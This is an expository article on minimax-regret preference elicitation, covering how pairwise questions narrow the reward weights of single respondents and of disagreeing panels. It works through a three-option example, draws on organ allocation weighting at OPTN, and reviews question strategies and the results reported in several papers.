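# Eliciting reward weights from panels that disagree with minimax-regret questions

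## Reward weights, pairwise questions and panels

Preference elicitation means learning what people want by asking them questions, usually so that a computer program can make or recommend a decision. Many decisions serve several objectives, and the program needs a reward weight for each one, a number for how much that objective counts. People find these weights hard to state directly, so researchers most often ask which of two outcomes a person prefers and infer the weights from the answers. One method, minimax-regret elicitation, chooses questions that limit the worst loss from acting on incomplete answers. It was designed for a single respondent, but public decisions more often depend on a panel, a group whose members each have their own weights.

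In the United States, for example, candidates for donor lungs are ranked by a score in which each part carries a fixed share of the points. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets these rules. Its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the weights before a recent change: 25% each for survival on the waiting list, survival after transplant and patient access (extra points for children and for people who once donated an organ), 15% for biological traits that make a candidate hard to match, and 10% for placement efficiency, which favours candidates close to the donor. In November 2025 OPTN's lung committee considered a higher weight on efficiency. Twelve members preferred no change for the time being; when asked for a fallback, nine chose a version with 15% and three abstained (OPTN 2025, committee minutes). Three days later the board of directors voted 30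 to 2 for 15% and cut every other weight in proportion (OPTN 2025, board meeting summary). Patients, carers and at least one transplant programme later objected in public comments.

The committee voted on score weights, but much of its discussion was about consequences. It had simulated results for each proposal, showing how far lungs would travel, how many people would die waiting, and how often children, short candidates and those with blood type O would get a transplant. With one formula for distance points, an efficiency weight of 18% cut travel by about 100 nautical miles and left deaths on the waiting list roughly level. With another, a weight of 15% cut travel by about the same distance, and deaths rose slightly, but within the confidence intervals. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues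 (2026) call the scoring rule the means and the system's results the ends. They argue that people should state preferences about the ends and let an optimisation program find the rule that best achieves them. From here on, "reward weights" means weights on ends.

### Outcome vectors and linear utility

An outcome vector x is a list of d numbers that states how well an option does on each of d objectives. Larger has to mean better throughout, so an analyst reverses the sign of a cost such as miles travelled. The reward weights w are d non-negative numbers, one per objective, and under the linear model a person's utility for x is the weighted sum

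u(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with one term per objective.

The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. Someone with weights 0.6 and 0.3 would give up two units of the second objective for one unit of the first. The weights therefore depend on the units of the objectives. If miles are counted in hundreds, the weight per unit has to be a hundred times larger to describe the same person. Zilberstein and colleagues address this by rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1.

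Analysts usually require the weights to sum to 1. The non-negative weight vectors that meet this requirement form the weight simplex. It is a line segment for two objectives, a triangle for three, and has d − 1 dimensions for d objectives.

The options are often policies rather than single acts. A Markov decision process models repeated choice. At each step the system is in some state, the decision maker takes an action and earns a reward, and chance determines the next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in every state. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) let each action earn a vector of rewards, with one entry per objective. For a self-driving car, the entries might be safety, speed and comfort. Summing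 the vectors over a whole run and averaging over chance gives the policy's expected total for each objective.

That list of totals is an outcome vector. The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so a person's expected utility from a policy is w times the policy's outcome vector. Two policies with the same outcome vector are therefore equally good to everyone, and choosing a policy amounts to choosing one of the outcome vectors that the available policies can produce.

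Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same form starting from an ordinary reward function, which has one unknown number for each pair of state and action. They describe a policy by how often it visits each pair, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is the sum, over all pairs, of the visit frequency times the reward, so the frequencies replace the outcome vector and the unknown rewards replace the weights.

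Linearity is a strong assumption, but one argument for it is that weaker assumptions could require far more questions. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if an analyst assumes only that more of an objective is never worse, finding the exact option with the highest total utility, even for two people, can take an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Each answer to a comparison carries less than two bits, so the number of questions can grow exponentially too. This worst-case result shows that elicitation needs to assume some structure in preferences, but it leaves open whether real people's preferences are linear.

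Decision analysts often use an additive model, which is slightly less restrictive than a linear one. It passes each objective through its own curve before taking the weighted sum, so the tenth extra year of life can count for less than the first. The model still requires preferential independence, which means that how a person trades two objectives against each other must not depend on the levels of the rest. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) describes individual interviews with 11 stakeholders that elicited weights, estimated the curves for the most important objectives and checked whether each person accepted the independence conditions. Once analysts know the curves, they can replace the raw scores with the curved ones and use the linear model again. However, the curves may also differ from person to person.

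### An example with three options and three members

A small example with two objectives and three options makes the later arguments easy to check. The options have outcome vectors A = (10, 0), B = (7, 6) and C = (0, 10). A is best on the first objective, C is best on the second, and B is a compromise. The panel must pick one option and cannot randomise, for instance by tossing a coin between A and C for an expected outcome of (5, 5).

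With two objectives a single number fixes the weights. Let t be the weight on the first objective, so that 1 − t is the weight on the second. The utilities are then

- A: 10t
- B: 7t + 6(1 − t) = 6 + t
- C: 10(1 − t) = 10 − 10t

B and C tie when 6 + t = 10 − 10t, which gives t = 4/11, or about 0.36. A and B tie when 10t = 6 + t, which gives t = 2/3. So C is best for t below 4/11, B between 4/11 and 2/3, and A above 2/3. Each of the panel's three members has a different favourite.

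| Member | t | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 | C |
| 2 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 6.55 | 4.5 | B |
| 3 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 1.0 | A |

An analyst who starts work with this panel sees none of these numbers, only answers to questions.

### What one answer reveals

A pairwise query shows a person two outcome vectors, x and y, and asks which they prefer. If they choose x, the linear model implies that w·x is larger than w·y, or

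(x − y)·w > 0.

The weight vectors that satisfy this lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. They form a half-space, and each answer is a cut that removes the vectors on the other side. When member 2 says that B is better than A, the cut is 6 + t > 10t, so t is below 2/3. When the same member says that B is better than C, a second cut puts t above 4/11. The feasible region is the set of weight vectors consistent with every answer so far, which here is the interval from 4/11 to 2/3. With three objectives, each cut is a straight line across a triangle, and the feasible region is a polygon.

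The region is always convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible weight vectors is also feasible. It also has flat sides, so standard optimisation programs can search it. Regan and Boutilier represent everything known about the rewards as a region of this kind, whether it comes from answers or from bounds an expert stated in advance.

If x is at least as good as y on every objective and better on one, asking someone to choose between them rules out no weights, because the model already predicts the answer for anyone who puts weight on that objective. A useful question has to trade a gain on one objective against a loss on another. Many interfaces also let people say that two outcomes are too close to call. Taken literally, this answer puts w exactly on the boundary, but Shao and colleagues take it to mean that the utilities differ by no more than some small ε, which leaves w in a thin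 slab around the boundary.

Comparisons cannot determine the length of w, because doubling every weight doubles every utility and changes no preference. A person who gives safety, speed and comfort the weights 3, 2 and 1 will answer every question exactly as someone with weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 would. The length therefore has to be fixed by a convention, called a normalisation, commonly by making the weights sum to 1 or making their squares sum to 1. For a single person the choice is harmless because, as Shao and colleagues observe, rescaling the weights leaves the best policy unchanged. The missing length matters more in a panel, because member 3 may care intensely about the whole decision and member 1 hardly at all, and no number of comparisons will show it. The choice of normalisation also affects the result when an analyst averages several people's weights.

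### Three causes of contradictory answers

Suppose an analyst has recorded the answers "C is better than B" and "A is better than B". The first requires t below 4/11 and the second requires t above 2/3. No weight satisfies both, so the feasible region is empty. At least three different situations can produce this pair of answers.

The contradictory answers may come from two people. Member 1 prefers C to B and member 3 prefers A to B, and both answered correctly. Their answers contradict each other only when pooled, that is, analysed as if one person had given them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) models this kind of disagreement: experts share an environment and objectives, but each has private weights, so their best policies differ. How much real groups disagree varies. Messick (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer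 2024*, reports an OPTN exercise in which 702 respondents compared candidate attributes in pairs. Patients, the general public and three groups of professionals all ranked the seven attributes in the same order. In an earlier exercise on livers, patients and caregivers set different priorities from transplant hospital staff. Even when group results agree, individuals within each group can disagree a good deal.

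Both answers may also have come from one person who made mistakes. Someone with t = 0.5 values B at 6.5 and A and C at 5 each, so they should choose B both times. If they misjudge each comparison by 1.5 units of utility, they could give both of the recorded answers. Zilberstein and colleagues allow for such errors by loosening each cut, so that choosing x over y implies only that (x − y)·w is at least −δ, where δ is the largest error the analyst allows for. The two answers leave t = 0.5 as the only feasible weight when δ = 1.5, and no feasible weight when δ is smaller.

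Alternatively, the person may have made no mistake and have a nonlinear utility. Someone who thinks half-measures are worthless might judge an option only by its better objective. They would score A and C at 10 and B at 7, so both of their answers would be right. A preference for balance can also be inconsistent with a linear utility. Someone with that preference might choose a fourth option at (4, 4) over both A, which requires t below 0.4, and C, which requires t above 0.6. No linear utility makes (4, 4) the best of those three, though the choice is understandable.

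The two answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the remedies differ. Recording who gave each answer is enough to separate members 1 and 3, because each then has their own non-empty feasible region. Asking the same question again helps to expose slips, which tend to be intermittent, while a non-linear preference should produce the same answer each time. A misreading of the question may also persist. Loosening the cuts is reasonable for slips, but with pooled answers it makes a real disagreement between members 1 and 3 look like errors by a single, fictitious moderate at t = 0.5.

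When a person has answered only a few questions, some weight vector will often fit their answers even if their utility is far from linear, so an absence of contradictions is weak evidence of linearity. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) derived weight sets for 80 individual evaluators of language-model output, using at most four comparisons from each, and found a weight vector that fitted all the answers for 78 of them. But the 80 evaluators answered only 180 questions in total, a little over two each.

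### A good choice now, or weights for later use

The number of questions an analyst needs to ask depends on which of two purposes the answers serve. One is to pick a good option from those available. Suppose a person's answers have narrowed t to between 0.4 and 0.6. B is best throughout that interval, so the analyst can stop asking, even though the weight is still quite uncertain. Regan and Boutilier build their method on the observation that a rough idea of the rewards is often enough to find a good or even optimal policy. They judge whether the idea is good enough by max regret, the most utility an option could lose against the best alternative under any weights still feasible.

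The other purpose is to recover weights that will work for options nobody has proposed yet. Suppose a new option D = (6, 7) is added. Its utility is 7 − t, compared with 6 + t for B, so D is better when t is below 0.5 and B is better when t is above 0.5. Knowing that t lies between 0.4 and 0.6 was enough to choose among A, B and C, but it isn't enough to choose between B and D. Zilberstein and colleagues want reusable weights because the supply of donors, the patients and clinical practice all change, and the set of achievable outcomes changes with them. They therefore ask about hypothetical outcome vectors, which need not be achievable under any current policy, and keep asking until the weights are nearly determined.

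A panel can sometimes reach the first goal without the second. Three people with t = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would all choose B, so they wouldn't need to discuss their weights, at least until D became available. The members in the example, at 0.2, 0.55 and 0.9, can't do this, because whichever of A, B and C the panel picks, two of them would have preferred something else.

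## How minimax-regret questioning works with one respondent

At every stage of minimax-regret elicitation, the analyst can name an option and state its max regret. Regret here means the utility lost because the analyst does not know the respondent's weights. If the max regret is too high, the analyst asks another question. *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) sets out the definitions, the algorithms and several ways of choosing questions. It is aimed at problems such as picking a rental car, where each product has dozens of features.

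### From pairwise regret to minimax regret

Let W be the feasible region, and suppose the analyst picks option x when y was also available. The respondent loses w·y − w·x, which depends on their weights. The pairwise max regret of x against y is the largest value this loss takes anywhere in the region:

PMR(x, y, W) = max over w in W of (w·y − w·x).

The max regret of x is its pairwise max regret against the most damaging rival:

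MR(x, W) = max over y of PMR(x, y, W).

Minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any available option achieves:

MMR(W) = min over x of MR(x, W).

These definitions describe a game in which the analyst picks an option and an adversary then picks the feasible weights and the rival option that make that choice look worst.

In the running example, t can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 before the analyst asks anything. Choosing B over C loses (10 − 10t) − (6 + t) = 4 − 11t, which is at most 4, at t = 0. Choosing B over A loses 9t − 6, which is at most 3, at t = 1. B therefore has a max regret of 4, with C as the rival. A and C each have a max regret of 10, so B is the minimax-regret option.

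An analyst could instead assign probabilities to the possible weights and choose the option with the highest expected utility, as Bayesian methods do. Boutilier and colleagues object that reasonable probabilities are hard to construct for a wide range of users, and that an option can be nearly optimal on average but far from optimal for the person who gets it. They report that procurement clients wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might be forgoing. Minimax regret provides such a guarantee, but it is cautious. B's loss of 4 occurs only if the respondent puts no weight on the first objective, and the rule counts that loss in full however unlikely that seems.

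### Asking, cutting and stopping

The procedure is a loop:

1. Compute the minimax-regret option and the rival that causes its max regret.
2. If the max regret is within a chosen tolerance, recommend the option and stop.
3. Otherwise ask a question, cut the feasible region according to the answer, and return to step 1.

In a current-solution query, the respondent compares the two options from step 1, which are B and C in the example. If the respondent prefers C, then t is below 4/11, C is best throughout the remaining range, and the analyst can stop after one question.

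If the respondent prefers B, then t lies between 4/11 and 1. B can no longer lose to C, but it can still lose 3 to A at t = 1. The answer also rules out t = 0, where A's loss was largest. A's worst case is now t = 4/11, where A is worth 40/11 and B is worth 70/11, a loss of 30/11 or about 2.73. This is less than B's possible loss of 3, so the recommendation moves from B to A even though the respondent preferred B.

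The next question compares A with B, and either answer settles the choice. At t = 4/11, B and C tie as the alternatives that give A the most regret, but C is no longer better than B anywhere in the range. Asking about A and C would cut the range at t = 0.5, and if the respondent chose A, either A or B could still be best.

| Answers so far | Range of t | Max regret of A | Max regret of B | Max regret of C | Recommendation |
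|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | B |
| C over B | 0 to 4/11 | 10 | 4 | 0 | C |
| B over C | 4/11 to 1 | 2.73 | 3 | 10 | A |
| B over C, B over A | 4/11 to 2/3 | 2.73 | 0 | 3.33 | B |
| B over C, A over B | 2/3 to 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | A |

If the three panel members were interviewed separately, each would end up with their favourite, member 1 after one question and the others after two. Their weights would still be known only roughly. For example, member 3's t could be anything above 2/3.

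With a tolerance of 3, the analyst would stop after "B over C" and recommend A. Member 2 would then get 5.5 instead of 6.55, a loss of 1.05, well below the guaranteed maximum of 2.73. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier note that further information can never raise minimax regret, so an analyst who runs out of time still has the best guarantee obtained so far. They also suggest weighing the burden of another question against the improvement it is likely to bring.

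Recommendations made before regret reaches zero can be fragile because the ranking of two options can depend on a third, a defect that Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose someone adds an option E = (5, 8) after the answer "B over C". E's max regret is 5, so the analyst wouldn't recommend it. But A could now lose 36/11, or about 3.27, to E, while B's max regret stays at 3. The recommendation goes back to B, although nobody has learned anything new about how the respondent compares A and B.

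The normalisation is harmless for one person once the weights are known, but it affects max regret, which compares losses at different weight vectors and so depends on the length of each. If the analyst made the squares of the weights sum to 1, instead of the weights themselves, the max regrets after "B over C" would be about 3.72 for A and 3 for B, and B would still be recommended. The normalisation stops mattering once max regret reaches zero, because the recommended option is then best under every feasible weight vector.

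### Computing the regrets

The loss w·y − w·x and the constraints that define the feasible region are all linear in the weights. Finding a pairwise max regret is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Wang and Boutilier solve one for every ordered pair of options and use the results to find the minimax-regret option. This takes six programs for three options and 9,900 for a hundred.

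This approach fails when the options are combinations of features and number in the millions. An analyst can still write the problem as a single program:

minimise M, subject to M ≥ w·y − w·x for every rival y and every w in W.

The program chooses x and M together, but it has far too many constraints to write down. Boutilier and colleagues therefore use constraint generation, which adds constraints only as needed. The program starts with a few rivals and finds the option with the smallest max regret against only those rivals. Because the adversary's choices are restricted, this value of M is a lower bound on minimax regret. A separate program then finds the option's true max regret, which is an upper bound. If the bounds differ, the first program adds the newly found rival to its list and repeats the process until they agree.

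In the example, suppose the list starts with rival A at t = 1. Against that rival alone, A is the best choice, with a loss of 0. But A's true max regret is 10, against C at t = 0, so C at t = 0 joins the list. B is now the best choice, with losses of 3 and 4. Its true max regret is also 4, so two constraints are enough.

The saving is substantial in larger problems. Boutilier and colleagues modelled a car-rental problem with about 62 billion configurations and found the minimax-regret option in 15 seconds using 63 constraints. A house-buying problem with 48 million configurations took half a second and seven constraints. Both problems had separate upper and lower bounds on each part of the utility function. Answers to pairwise comparisons constrain several parts jointly, so finding the true max regret requires a more complicated program that chooses the rival and the worst weights at the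 same time.

Regan and Boutilier apply the same procedure to policies in Markov decision processes, where finding the most damaging rival takes the most computation. Their exact program needs a whole-number variable for every pair of state and action, which limits it to small problems. Allowing fractional values made the calculation much faster, with an average error in minimax regret well under 10%. Their policies can also randomise, which may lower max regret. If the panel in the example could randomise, after "B over C" it could choose A with probability 11/21 and B otherwise, cutting max regret from 2.73 to 1.43.

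Finding the best option can be hard even when the weights are known, as with a route through 300 cities that has to do well on several objectives. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) replaces the exact search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters a population of weight vectors. A standard solver finds a good route for each vector, and regret-based questions then compare only the routes found. On problems with 300 cities and seven objectives, the method used at most 25 questions. However, a low max regret among the routes found does not limit the loss against a better route that the search missed.

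### Choosing the next question

The loop works with any kind of question, but the choice of question largely determines how long it runs. Boutilier and colleagues compared several strategies that use bound queries, which ask whether a single utility value is at least some number b. An analyst can phrase a bound query as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, but the answer concerns only one value.

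The halve-largest-gap strategy asks about the value with the widest interval between its bounds and sets b at the midpoint. If there are n unknown values and their intervals initially limit minimax regret to m, then n·log₂(m/ε) questions are guaranteed to reduce it to ε. For 50 values and a hundredfold reduction, that is about 330 questions. The strategy's weakness is that it asks about values that have no bearing on any option worth choosing.

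The current-solution strategy limits questions to values that affect the minimax-regret option or its rival. In the pairwise version, the respondent compares the two options directly. If they prefer the minimax-regret option, its pairwise max regret against that rival falls to zero. If they prefer the rival, minimax regret may not fall, though the cut is usually large. Either answer is consistent with earlier ones, because the feasible region contains weights that would produce it.

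In simulations with error-free respondents, the current-solution strategy reduced minimax regret in the car-rental problem from about 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2% in 80 questions. Halve-largest-gap did much worse. These simulations used bound queries. Boutilier and colleagues expected the pairwise version to work well too but did not test it.

The current-solution query is a rule of thumb, and the example shows that it is not always the best question. If there is time for only one question, comparing B with C, as the strategy recommends, guarantees a minimax regret of at most 2.73 afterwards. Comparing A with C splits the range at t = 0.5 and guarantees 1.5 whichever way the respondent answers. However, comparing B with C could settle the choice with one answer, which comparing A with C cannot do.

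An analyst could therefore always pick the question with the largest guaranteed reduction in minimax regret. Wang and Boutilier found that this rule can stall, because sometimes every available question has at least one answer that leaves minimax regret unchanged. The guaranteed reduction is then zero for every question, even though the other answer might help a great deal. Averaging the reduction over the two answers avoids this, but it can select a question whose useful answer is impossible given what the respondent has already said. Weighting each answer by its probability solves that problem as well, but it brings back some of the probabilities that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

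Polyhedral methods, another family of strategies, aim to shrink the feasible region as fast as possible, regardless of which options are available. They usually design a question first and accept whatever cut it produces, so successive cuts can be nearly parallel and remove little. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, choose the cuts first. They take the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the region, lay out cuts at right angles to one another, and solve linear equations to find pairs of outcomes that would produce those cuts. They prove that if the respondent makes no errors, the region's diameter shrinks by roughly a constant factor with each round of cuts (a linear rate). In their experiments with linear utilities, the method converged about as fast as the older polyhedral method.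 The guarantee is most useful to an analyst who wants to reuse the weights.

### Regan and Boutilier's experiments

Regan and Boutilier measured how much uncertainty an analyst can leave unresolved. They also used bound queries, each about the reward for one action in one state, so their results are only indirect evidence about pairwise comparisons of outcome vectors. They set b at the midpoint of the reward's interval, so each answer halved that interval. Their current-solution strategy multiplied each interval's width by how often the minimax-regret policy or its rival visited the state and took the action, then chose the interval with the largest product.

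The experiment used 20 random decision processes, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. A simulated respondent answered every question correctly from a hidden reward function. The experiment combined the two question strategies with two rules for choosing a policy, minimax regret and maximin. Maximin picks the policy with the highest worst-case utility, without comparing it with what other policies would have achieved.

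Minimax regret with current-solution queries brought max regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or under two per unknown reward. The policy it recommended was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove it. By the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% under halve-largest-gap. The current-solution strategy found an optimal policy while leaving most of the reward uncertainty in place because it asked nothing about most state-action pairs and up to eight questions about a few important ones.

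A second experiment divided computing resources between two servers as demand changed. It had 90 states and ten actions, or 900 state-action pairs. Max regret and the true loss both fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the pairs. Maximin with its own current-solution queries covered 68%. The problem's structure helped, since the total reward was built from separate utilities for each server, and these never fell as resources increased. The respondents in this scenario were the servers, which would have to run computationally intensive simulations to answer. Two hundred questions may be acceptable there, but most people would tolerate far fewer.

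### Planning a short questionnaire

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, designed their method for people, with housing allocation as the main application, and plan for around ten pairwise comparisons. In their offline version the analyst fixes all K questions in advance. This suits paper questionnaires and studies that need to compare different people's answers to the same questions. The best set of questions solves

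min over questions, max over answers, min over x, max over w and y of (w·y − w·x),

where w ranges over the weights consistent with the answers. The analyst picks the questions, the answers turn out to be as unhelpful as possible, the analyst recommends an option, and the weights then turn out as badly as possible for that option.

The example shows that planning ahead can change which questions to ask, because the best set of questions may not include the best single question. The best single question compares A with C. The best pair compares B with C and A with B, and it leaves zero regret whatever the answers are. Any fixed pair that includes A against C can leave a minimax regret of 1.5.

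In the adaptive version, the analyst sees each answer before choosing the next question. Planning the entire sequence is much harder than choosing a fixed set, so Vayanos and colleagues choose each question as if it were the last. In the example, the analyst first asks the respondent to choose between A and C. The second question compares A and B if the respondent chose A, or B and C if they chose C. This also reduces regret to zero in two questions.

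Vayanos and colleagues prove that even computing the worst-case regret of a fixed questionnaire is NP-hard when there are only two options to recommend, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. The number of possible answer patterns doubles with each question and reaches 1,024 for ten questions. Respondents may say that they are indifferent, but the calculation can ignore this answer because it never increases the worst-case regret.

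The offline problem can be written as a mixed-binary linear program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1 and the rest can take any value in a range. The binary variables record which two outcomes appear in each question. The solution contains a questionnaire and a recommended option for each pattern of answers to it. Covering the worst case over the weights would normally require infinitely many constraints, but linear programming duality replaces them with a finite number of extra variables that certify an upper limit on the loss. To keep the program manageable, the algorithm starts with only a few answer patterns. It then repeatedly finds a pattern for which the current questionnaire doesn't meet its claimed guarantee, adds that pattern and solves the program again.

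The method also allows for mistakes. Zilberstein and colleagues give every answer the same allowance δ, whereas Vayanos and colleagues set one budget Γ for the whole questionnaire. Choosing x over y in question k implies only that

(x − y)·w ≥ −εₖ, with every εₖ ≥ 0 and ε₁ + … + ε_K ≤ Γ.

The error budget Γ allows a respondent one error of size Γ or several smaller ones, but not large errors on every question. For normally distributed errors, the researchers suggest a budget that grows with the square root of the number of questions. This budget may be too small when many questions compare options of nearly equal value, because the formula lets errors in opposite directions cancel, while the amounts counted against the budget are never negative.

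Even a small budget can change a recommendation. With Γ = 1, "B over C" implies only that t is at least 3/11. A's max regret is then about 4.55 and B's is 3, so the recommendation stays at B instead of moving to A. If the respondent also prefers B to A, B's max regret falls only to 1, rather than to 0, because either answer could be wrong by one unit.

Vayanos and colleagues also study maximin as an alternative to minimax regret. They find that if the available options include all mixtures of one another, no set of questions improves the utility that maximin can guarantee. In the running example, the best option is worth least at t = 4/11, where it is worth 70/11, or about 6.36. The panel could guarantee 6.36 without asking anything by choosing B with probability 10/11 and C otherwise. Learning that t is exactly 4/11 would not raise that guarantee, but it would reduce regret to zero, so questions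 can still be useful under minimax regret.

Vayanos and colleagues tested both criteria on randomly generated data. For maximin, they scaled guaranteed utility so that 0 means no questions were asked and 1 means the weights are fully known. One, five and ten optimised offline questions achieved averages of 0.62, 0.72 and 0.78, compared with 0.25, 0.44 and 0.56 for random questions. For minimax regret, average normalised regret was 0.51 with optimised offline questions and 0.66 with random ones. That is a reduction of less than a quarter, although they describe it as an improvement by a factor of two.

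The adaptive version was tested on 50 simulated respondents per dataset and compared with random questions and four published methods. Guaranteed regret is the upper bound on regret that the analyst can establish from the answers. True rank is the recommended option's position in the respondent's actual preference order.

| Method | Worst guaranteed regret | Average guaranteed regret | Average true rank |
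|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive minimax regret | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.72 |
| Ellipsoidal, based on Bayesian updating | 0.58 | 0.41 | 1.95 |
| Robust, with a limit on wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| Random questions | 0.77 | 0.54 | 2.56 |
| Polyhedral | 0.82 | 0.59 | 2.65 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral | 0.83 | 0.62 | 2.66 |

The minimax-regret method did best on every measure. Its guarantees were much stronger than the ellipsoidal method's, but the true rank of the option it recommended was only slightly better, so much of the benefit came from being able to prove that a recommendation was good. The comparison did not include the current-solution strategy, which asks about the minimax-regret option and its rival, so it does not show how much the heavier computation improves on that simpler approach.

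## What a few answers reveal about one person's weights

The answers "B over C" and "B over A" reduce member 2's max regret to zero, but t could still be anything from 4/11 to 2/3. One unit of the second objective could therefore be worth anywhere from 1.75 units of the first (at t = 4/11) to half a unit (at t = 2/3).

### Zero regret holds for one list of options

If option D = (6, 7) from the earlier example joins the list, B's regret against D could reach 3/11, or about 0.27, at t = 4/11. D's regret against B could reach 1/3, at t = 2/3, so the analyst still recommends B, but B's max regret is no longer zero. Adding an option at (8, 2) instead would have kept it at zero, because that option is better than B only when t is above 0.8.

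Anyone who wants to reuse the weights, or publish them as a statement of what matters, therefore needs a separate measure of their accuracy. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) measures both the distance between the learned and true weights and the regret from choosing with the learned weights. It divides average regret by the average gap between the best and worst available utilities, so that choices with little at stake count for less. Its worst-case regret is the largest loss divided by the largest gap.

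A third goal is to predict a person's answers to further questions, which is also possible without knowing the weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, compare an analyst who cannot choose the comparisons with one who can. They prove that the first can learn to predict answers efficiently but, for many sources of comparisons, cannot recover the weights even if every answer is correct. For example, if a source only produces pairs on which everyone with t between 0.3 and 0.7 agrees, then after a thousand answers from member 2 the analyst could predict the next one perfectly and still not know where in that range t lies. An analyst who chooses the questions can ask about pairs that split the range, and Ge and colleagues show that this analyst can learn the weights efficiently.

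### When low regret does determine the weights

Minimax regret can measure weights accurately if the set of options is rich enough. Zilberstein and colleagues show this for the set of all non-negative outcome vectors of length 1, which is a quarter circle when there are two objectives. They also normalise the weights so that their squares sum to 1. The true weights are u.

The best option for someone with weights u is then the outcome vector x = u. It has utility u·u = 1, and every other vector of length 1 has less. Choosing an option therefore amounts to naming an estimate of the weights. If the analyst chooses û, the respondent loses 1 − û·u. The squared distance between the estimate and the truth is

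‖û − u‖² = 1 + 1 − 2û·u = 2(1 − û·u),

so the loss is exactly half of it. Taking the worst case over the feasible region gives

max regret of û = ½ × the largest value of ‖û − u‖² over all feasible u.

For member 2, the best estimate lies halfway between the two extreme directions, and its max regret over the quarter circle is about 0.043. That is small relative to the best possible utility of 1, but the true weights could still be 0.29 away from the estimate. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.05, the analyst has to reduce max regret to 0.00125. Three more questions, each halving the remaining angle, would be enough.

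The identity holds because each direction on the quarter circle has its own best option, so any uncertainty about direction leaves some regret. If the only options are A, B and C, B is best for a range of directions, and choosing B leaves no regret anywhere in that range, however wide it is.

Accuracy in the weights does carry over to other sets of options. Suppose û is within ε of u, and the analyst picks the option x that is best according to û. For any rival y, û·(y − x) is at most zero, so

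u·(y − x) ≤ (u − û)·(y − x) ≤ ε‖y − x‖.

The respondent can lose at most ε times the distance between the two outcome vectors, whichever options turn up later.

### How many questions the weights require

Member 1 settled on C after one question, but estimating the weights accurately can take many more. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that any method guaranteed to estimate utilities to within ε, for every outcome vector of length 1, needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) questions in the worst case.

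The proof places as many weight vectors as possible on the simplex, far enough apart that no estimate is within ε of two of them. Their number grows like (1/ε)^(d−1). Each answer is "the first", "the second" or "too close to call", so there are at most 3^Q possible records of Q answers. If there are fewer records than vectors, two vectors produce the same record and receive the same estimate, which must be more than ε away from at least one of them. With six objectives, halving ε makes room for about 32 times as many vectors, which raises the minimum number of questions by about three.

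An analyst planning a survey also wants an upper limit on the number of questions, preferably before asking the first one. With minimax-regret elicitation and many cutting-plane methods, the analyst can report the remaining uncertainty at any time but cannot promise in advance how many questions a given accuracy will take. Wei and colleagues give such a limit for their method of right-angled cuts. For six objectives and a maximum error of 0.05, starting from the whole simplex, their formula gives 165 questions. (The error is measured on five of the weights, since the sixth follows from them.) The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of objectives and assumes that the respondent never makes a mistake.

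Zilberstein and colleagues obtain an advance limit in a different way, by adapting an algorithm from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) that finds the best of a finite set of points using comparisons alone. They cover the set of unit-length outcome vectors with a fine grid, which has millions of points for six objectives, and repeat the following steps, known as iterative sieving:

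1. Draw a small random sample of grid points and have the respondent sort it through pairwise comparisons.
2. Work out which other points the ordering already shows to be worse than the top one. If x₁ beats x₂ and x₂ beats x₃, then x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃ both have positive utility, and so does any sum of positive multiples of them.
3. Discard those points and draw a new sample from the rest.

In the original algorithm, each round removes at least half of the points on average. The last remaining point is the estimate of the weights, because the best outcome vector is u itself.

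### The six-objective simulations

Zilberstein and colleagues compared sieving with a cutting-plane method, which keeps an estimate near the centre of the feasible region and asks about two outcome vectors that the estimate rates as equal. They also tested Ge and colleagues' algorithm, under the name attribute-wise binary search, and a hybrid that starts with cutting planes and finishes with sieving. They used the version of minimax regret described above, which measures regret over all unit-length outcome vectors. They tested each method on recovering the same 20 random weight vectors at each level of accuracy, with a limit of 250 questions and no errors in the answers.

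| Method | Growth of the advance limit | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute-wise binary search | d log(d/ε) | About the same as the hybrid |
| Hybrid | Sieving's limit plus a fixed number | Fewer than cutting planes |
| Cutting planes | No advance limit | Up to about 50 |
| Minimax regret | No advance limit | More than the hybrid |
| Iterative sieving | d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) | Over 100 for small ε |
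| Random questions | No advance limit | Target not reached after 250 |

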